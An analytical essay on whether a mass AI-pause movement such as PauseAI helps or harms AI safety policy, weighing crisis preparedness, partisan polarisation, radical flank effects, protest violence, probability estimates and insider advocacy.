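With 100,000 chips it would take about three days. Inspectors who started looking for the computers after the law passed could easily be too late. Someone must decide beforehand which data centres have to report, who may inspect them and what records they must keep. An international pause would also need a way for rival governments to check each other without exposing military or commercial secrets.

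A contact list should name the people who will handle the next incident. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and inform Congress's response. Campaigners could agree now whom to call in the caucus, the Commerce Department and the offices of the three bills' sponsors. They should also know which independent experts can explain an incident the same day, because officials may not call a campaign again if it gets the facts wrong.

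Finally, a few people need authority to commit the campaign within days. The White House met the companies 14 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. A federation that spent a week consulting its chapters and another settling the wording would have had nothing to send before the meeting. Members could set limits in advance, for instance by letting negotiators accept a temporary halt but not a clause that overrides stronger state laws.

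All this costs money and may go unused. But a campaign can't know when the event will come, and it might come before the campaign is ready. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year of an event that could create an opportunity to pass a rule, and four years remain before the rule would come too late. A campaign that is ready now has a 76% chance of seeing at least one such event in time (1 − 0.7⁴). If it needs two years to prepare, that chance falls to 51%.

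## Could a mass movement do more harm than good?

Preparing for a sudden event is worthwhile only if the people who then write to their legislators ask for something that helps. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that they often wouldn't. He thinks a mass movement would get stuck on outdated demands or be pulled towards those of other groups, and would make serious safety work harder along the way.

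### One demand in a changing field

Leicht starts from the view that nobody yet knows which AI policies will still be useful in a few years. Companies can get better answers by training a larger model or by giving a model more computing power while it works, and a rule about one may not limit the other. He says that if a movement had been built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or a limit on training runs near 10²⁵ operations, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put the same training threshold in the bill they introduced a year later. They may want a rule that covers nearly every leading model, but a threshold can easily stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply.

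Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies and needs one clear demand. A call to pause stays relevant longer than a numerical limit because it applies to whatever systems are most capable at the time. But a treaty has to define what must stop. If it banned only large training runs, a company could keep improving its AI in other ways while the marchers believed they had won.

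Leicht also thinks movements find it hard to change their demands. People judge a movement by the demand they joined for, so dropping it can feel like betrayal and cause a split. His example is Britain's Leave campaign, which united people with very different complaints about the European Union. They didn't stay together for another cause, and UKIP, the party most identified with leaving, did badly in the years after the referendum.

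PauseAI's leaders call a pause a tool and promise to support a better option if one appears. But they also rely on keeping the demand for a pause fixed to stop outsiders from taking over the movement, and they have put "pause" in the organisation's name. These aims conflict, because a demand that outsiders can't change will also be hard for the leaders to revise when the evidence changes.

The nuclear freeze campaigners did change course, from seeking a general freeze to opposing the MX missile and nuclear tests, and they could count the missiles that Congress cancelled. Leicht points out that road-safety campaigners could similarly move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. No such count exists for the risk of extinction. If a company cancels a public release but keeps using the model internally, campaigners may celebrate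 even though the danger is as great as before.

Another of his premises is that arguments about losing control of AI don't hold a mass audience. One researcher's warning about extinction weakened that premise in September 2026, when it brought PauseAI hundreds of volunteers in a week. But candidates won votes with other subjects. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, attributes the success of campaigns for regulation to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and data centres. PauseAI does something similar with its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job". The campaign attracted six partner organisations in France, but nobody has reported how many of the people it reached went on to worry about extinction.

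Leicht concludes that a movement may end up fighting for the wrong thing, since a law that does nothing about dangerous systems could satisfy supporters who just want "AI regulation". Fournes answers that people who understand catastrophic risk would help any serious policy, including inspections or an international agency. That is true only if those people can tell a serious policy from a popular one. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects children's online safety and chip export controls to have the best chance in the new Congress. Chip controls could affect frontier AI, but a children's safety law is the kind of law Leicht describes. Legislators would probably favour it even without marches, because it can win votes from both parties.

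PauseAI's replies therefore answer part of the objection. One simple demand is a reasonable way to gather people, and most volunteers don't need to follow every technical argument. But it is still unclear who would tell volunteers that the demand has changed, and whether they would listen.

### Would organised support look bought?

Leicht fears that a movement would also undermine existing support. He credits the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly to conservative opponents, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and to senators' belief that ordinary voters were angry. If safety donors had organised those voters beforehand, the ban's supporters could have called the anger artificial. A senator cares about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, so they are less persuasive if there is evidence that somebody paid to assemble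 them.

Groups with secret or concentrated funding do face this danger. Critics could easily attack Pull the Plug over its anonymous donor from the AI industry. But the 2026 elections suggest that money doesn't always discredit a cause. Anthropic and its staff openly paid for much of the campaign for regulation, and many politicians still treated the results as a sign of public anger. However, votes are harder to dismiss than letters, and a march of 300 people lacks both the votes and the money that campaign had.

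A mass movement could also harm expert advocates. Few people know the field well, so Leicht expects the public to judge all AI safety work by its most visible protesters. Fournes partly agrees, saying that Yoshua Bengio and people like him deliberately keep their distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle position. This shows that experts see a risk in being linked with a protest group, but it also suggests they can avoid much of the harm by staying separate.

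Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow organisations that represent young people, workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups have a clearly defined membership and are less likely to drift from their aims. But they would have little reason to campaign for a pause. If they quietly shared donors with AI safety organisations and this became known, it could also look worse than an open campaign.

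A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes a more basic objection in the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's post. The commenter argues that there will be a public movement about AI anyway, and that if PauseAI doesn't lead it, a group concerned with jobs or copyright will. Opposition to data centres since then strongly supports the first of these predictions. Leicht could still reply that safety experts should stay away from such a movement, but he can no longer assume that their absence would prevent one.

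### Is AI safety becoming one party's cause?

A movement that grows inside one party may win that party's support but lose the other's. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that this happened in American climate politics and that AI campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". His organisation welcomes people from both parties if they accept its proposals.

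Evidence since the November elections points to a partisan split, though not yet a complete one. On 4 November, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda from its first day in control of Congress. Casar replied "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. President Trump said he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence. In the NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The 26-point gap is large, but 39% of Republican voters is still millions of people.

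Money and advertising are pulling the issue in the same direction. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes groups that want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. By Gage's count, two of these groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Public First tried to support both parties. Of the nine Public First candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. She warns that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so these results may have had little to do with AI. A strategist could still conclude that helping Republicans on this issue is a waste of money.

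According to ynet, no Democratic advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. A Republican who agrees with local opponents of data centres now risks sounding like a Democrat.

Marches for a pause were far too small to cause much of this. Trump's enthusiasm for AI, the industry's donations and unpopular building projects probably mattered much more. Insider advocacy can polarise an issue too. One of its main American successes, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, was revoked when the presidency changed party.

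A partisan movement can still get laws passed. Democrats passed the largest American climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to end many of its tax credits early. But the procedure is for taxes and spending, so it would be of little use for halting AI training, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. For the next two years, campaigners for a pause need Republican votes, so polarisation would hurt them more than it would hurt a movement that can wait.

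Several Republicans have not ruled out cooperating. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill on liability for AI developers, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor in the House. Pause campaigners could test their influence by checking whether they have persuaded any Republican office to support such a bill, which they could not learn from drawing a larger crowd in San Francisco or Manhattan.

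### When recruits care about something else

The founding director of PauseAI Australia thinks about half of recruits care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances, and calls the danger of becoming a general anti-AI group "a real one". The estimate comes from one volunteer's experience, not a survey. The chapter tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. When somebody raises data centres, volunteers stick to the facts and return to extinction.

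If the estimate is right, growth alone would change a chapter. Suppose that 90 of its first 100 members care most about extinction. It then recruits 400 people, of whom half do. The share falls from 90% to

(90 + 200) ÷ 500 = 58%

Another few thousand recruits of the same kind would bring it close to 50%. The central organisation could still control the official message through its charter and licence, but it couldn't make volunteers work hard on something that doesn't interest them. They might leave as soon as a government protected jobs.

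There are early signs of this problem. A marcher who attended the London protest in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. The same person disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that, in the discussion after the march, people worried about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The marcher remembered each table listing its concerns, and said the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. This is one attendee's memory against the organisers' report, but it suggests that campaigners can easily assume that people who march together want the same thing.

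Another commenter relayed a worry that opponents could take over the result even if the movement kept its demand. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants protested against the railways' prices. Critics have long accused it of coming to protect the railways from competition. An AI regulator could similarly let the largest companies continue while shielding them from smaller rivals. But insiders who win a regulator by quiet lobbying face the same danger, perhaps with fewer people watching. This is a reason to examine the powers and appointments in a bill, whether a movement or insiders asked for it.

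### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. The activist was reportedly a senior member of StopAI, according to Transformer. StopAI and PauseAI both condemned all violence. PauseAI also forbids its members from breaking the law, and its leaders promise to publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence.

Two attacks followed in April 2026, neither of them fatal. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an unknown attacker targeted the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a $500 million data centre in his district. The councillor and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened people at the company's headquarters.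 He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including two of attempted murder.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, examined both cases. They thought opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but they found no link between the attackers and no sign of a coordinated campaign. Most opposition remains peaceful. In July, Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents.

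A larger movement might make attacks more likely, because more people would hear that AI could kill everyone and a few might decide that any action to stop it was justified. It might also prevent attacks by giving frightened people something lawful to do. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as inevitable can breed desperation. Da Rui and Fournes want to replace that fatalism with useful work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and two attacks are far too few to tell.

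Campaigners have more control over what they say than over what strangers do. They can call AI development dangerous and still make clear that violence is wrong and would hurt the cause. Rejecting violence would matter even if attacks had no political effect, but research gives a fair idea of what effect they might have.

### What disruption and violence do to support

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 for *Agenda Seeding* (2020). In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. To isolate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King, just as the Tea Party study had used rainfall. Wasow estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide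 that year's presidential election.

The range is wide, and white voters' reactions to riots in 1968 also depended on their views about race. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, compared votes on ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that local support for spending on public schools increased. Violence therefore doesn't always push voters to the right, but an AI campaign would be reckless to rely on this exception.

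Disruption without violence has more mixed effects. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) in which participants read about protests. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked roads or damaged property than to those that protested more mildly.

A group can become unpopular and still help its more moderate allies. This is called the positive radical flank effect, in which the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics improves how people see the rest. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

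Surveys found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other events could explain part of the small rise. Some of the researchers also worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is broadly sympathetic to it.

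Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. The protesters were unpopular and said they had failed, but Transformer reports that moderate groups then made progress. Home insulation was already a respectable policy with obvious benefits. An AI pause is much less familiar, so some people may first hear of it when protesters block a road.

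Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can clearly tell them apart. That is a serious problem here because few people could explain the difference between StopAI, Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and PauseAI US, two of which share a name. The experiments gave participants a clear description of each group, which most newspaper readers won't have.

### Working through the 0.5% estimate

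Even a small risk of harm matters if a movement has little chance of success. A critic of PauseAI UK put the chance of its mass-march scenario at 0.5%, by multiplying three guesses:

chance = *P*(attendance keeps doubling) × *P*(a large enough catastrophe) × *P*(the government acts)

= 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

The result changes in proportion to each guess, but some guesses have more room to change than others.

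| What changes | Doubling continues | Catastrophe | Government acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Growth is certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Growth is unlikely | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Joseph Miller's guess about catastrophe | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Government is much more responsive | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| More catastrophe and a responsive government | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5% |

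Knowing for certain that the protests would keep growing could at most double the estimate, while learning that governments usually give in after a catastrophe could multiply it several times.

The formula treats continued doubling as essential, but a frightening disaster could fill the streets anyway. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 30% chance, and that afterwards the government acts with a chance of 50% if the movement has kept growing and 20% if it hasn't. Then

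0.3 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 10.5%

This is the chance that the government acts, not the amount PauseAI UK adds to that chance. The critic noted that a protest of this size might happen without the group, and that Britain might have little influence over a treaty. If the chance without PauseAI UK were 8%, the group would add 2.5 percentage points. If one British attempt in ten led to a treaty, the group would add only 0.25 points to the chance of a treaty.

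Nobody knows the right figure for Britain's influence. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a treaty would be about three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers instead of Australian ones. A PauseAI Australia volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry could propose terms without appearing to surrender to either side.

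The estimate also leaves out smaller successes. Miller says that Iqbal Mohamed, a member of the British Parliament, proposed one of PauseAI UK's amendments to a cybersecurity bill in 2026, which didn't require a million people to march. The estimate also leaves out the harm a movement could do to insiders' work. Suppose that insiders have a 10% chance of winning a good national law, and that the movement's reputation reduces it to 9%. If the law and the treaty were equally valuable, that one-point loss would outweigh a 0.25-point gain in the chance of a treaty. If the treaty were worth ten times as much, the movement's expected benefit would be 2.5 times its expected harm. So someone who accepts the critic's low odds can still support the movement if they think a treaty is worth far more than a national law and the damage to insiders would be small.

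### Movement building, insider advocacy and research

Insiders have the better record so far. Transformer credits them with Biden's executive order on AI, the safety tests in the EU's AI Act and the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from leading companies, though Biden's order and parts of the EU's law proved fragile.

The US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to fit into PauseAI's argument. The commenter from CeSIA pointed out that the government acted without any visible public demand. Fournes replied that one executive can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international agreement would hurt powerful interests for much longer. The order didn't last long, which supports his point about durability. But if transformative AI is only a year or two away, a well-timed temporary order could help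 more than a durable law that comes too late.

| Approach | If transformative AI is about two years away | If it is ten or more years away |
|---|---|---|
| Movement building | Can supply calls and meetings for bills that already exist; very unlikely to produce a mass march | Could build a constituency that defends rules through several elections |
| Insider advocacy | Can improve bills, emergency orders and company promises | May lose its gains when governments change, unless voters defend them |
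| Technical research on safety | Helps if answers come quickly and companies use them | Has more time to find answers, and a pause would add to it |

Technical researchers don't need to persuade a majority in Congress, because companies may adopt a safety method that is cheap and works. If the method is expensive or slows a company down, someone will probably have to make the company use it. Research also gives people using the other two approaches something to ask for, such as a reliable way to check whether a system is safe.

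Britain's campaign against the slave trade combined work inside Parliament with growing popular support. Miller finds its success encouraging because slavery was profitable and deeply embedded in the economy, as AI may become. But the law banning the trade came 20 years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three more decades. On the shortest AI timelines, campaigners would have to rely mainly on insiders, backed by whatever public support already exists.

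The approaches compete mainly for money. Da Rui and Fournes list "crowding out" among their possible failures and say they try to attract donors who wouldn't otherwise support AI safety. People are less interchangeable than money. A software developer who joined PauseAI in early 2026 and left his job in March to volunteer full time wrote that he could not have worked in AI safety research. A skilled legislative drafter or machine-learning researcher would give up much more by spending the same hours organising a march.
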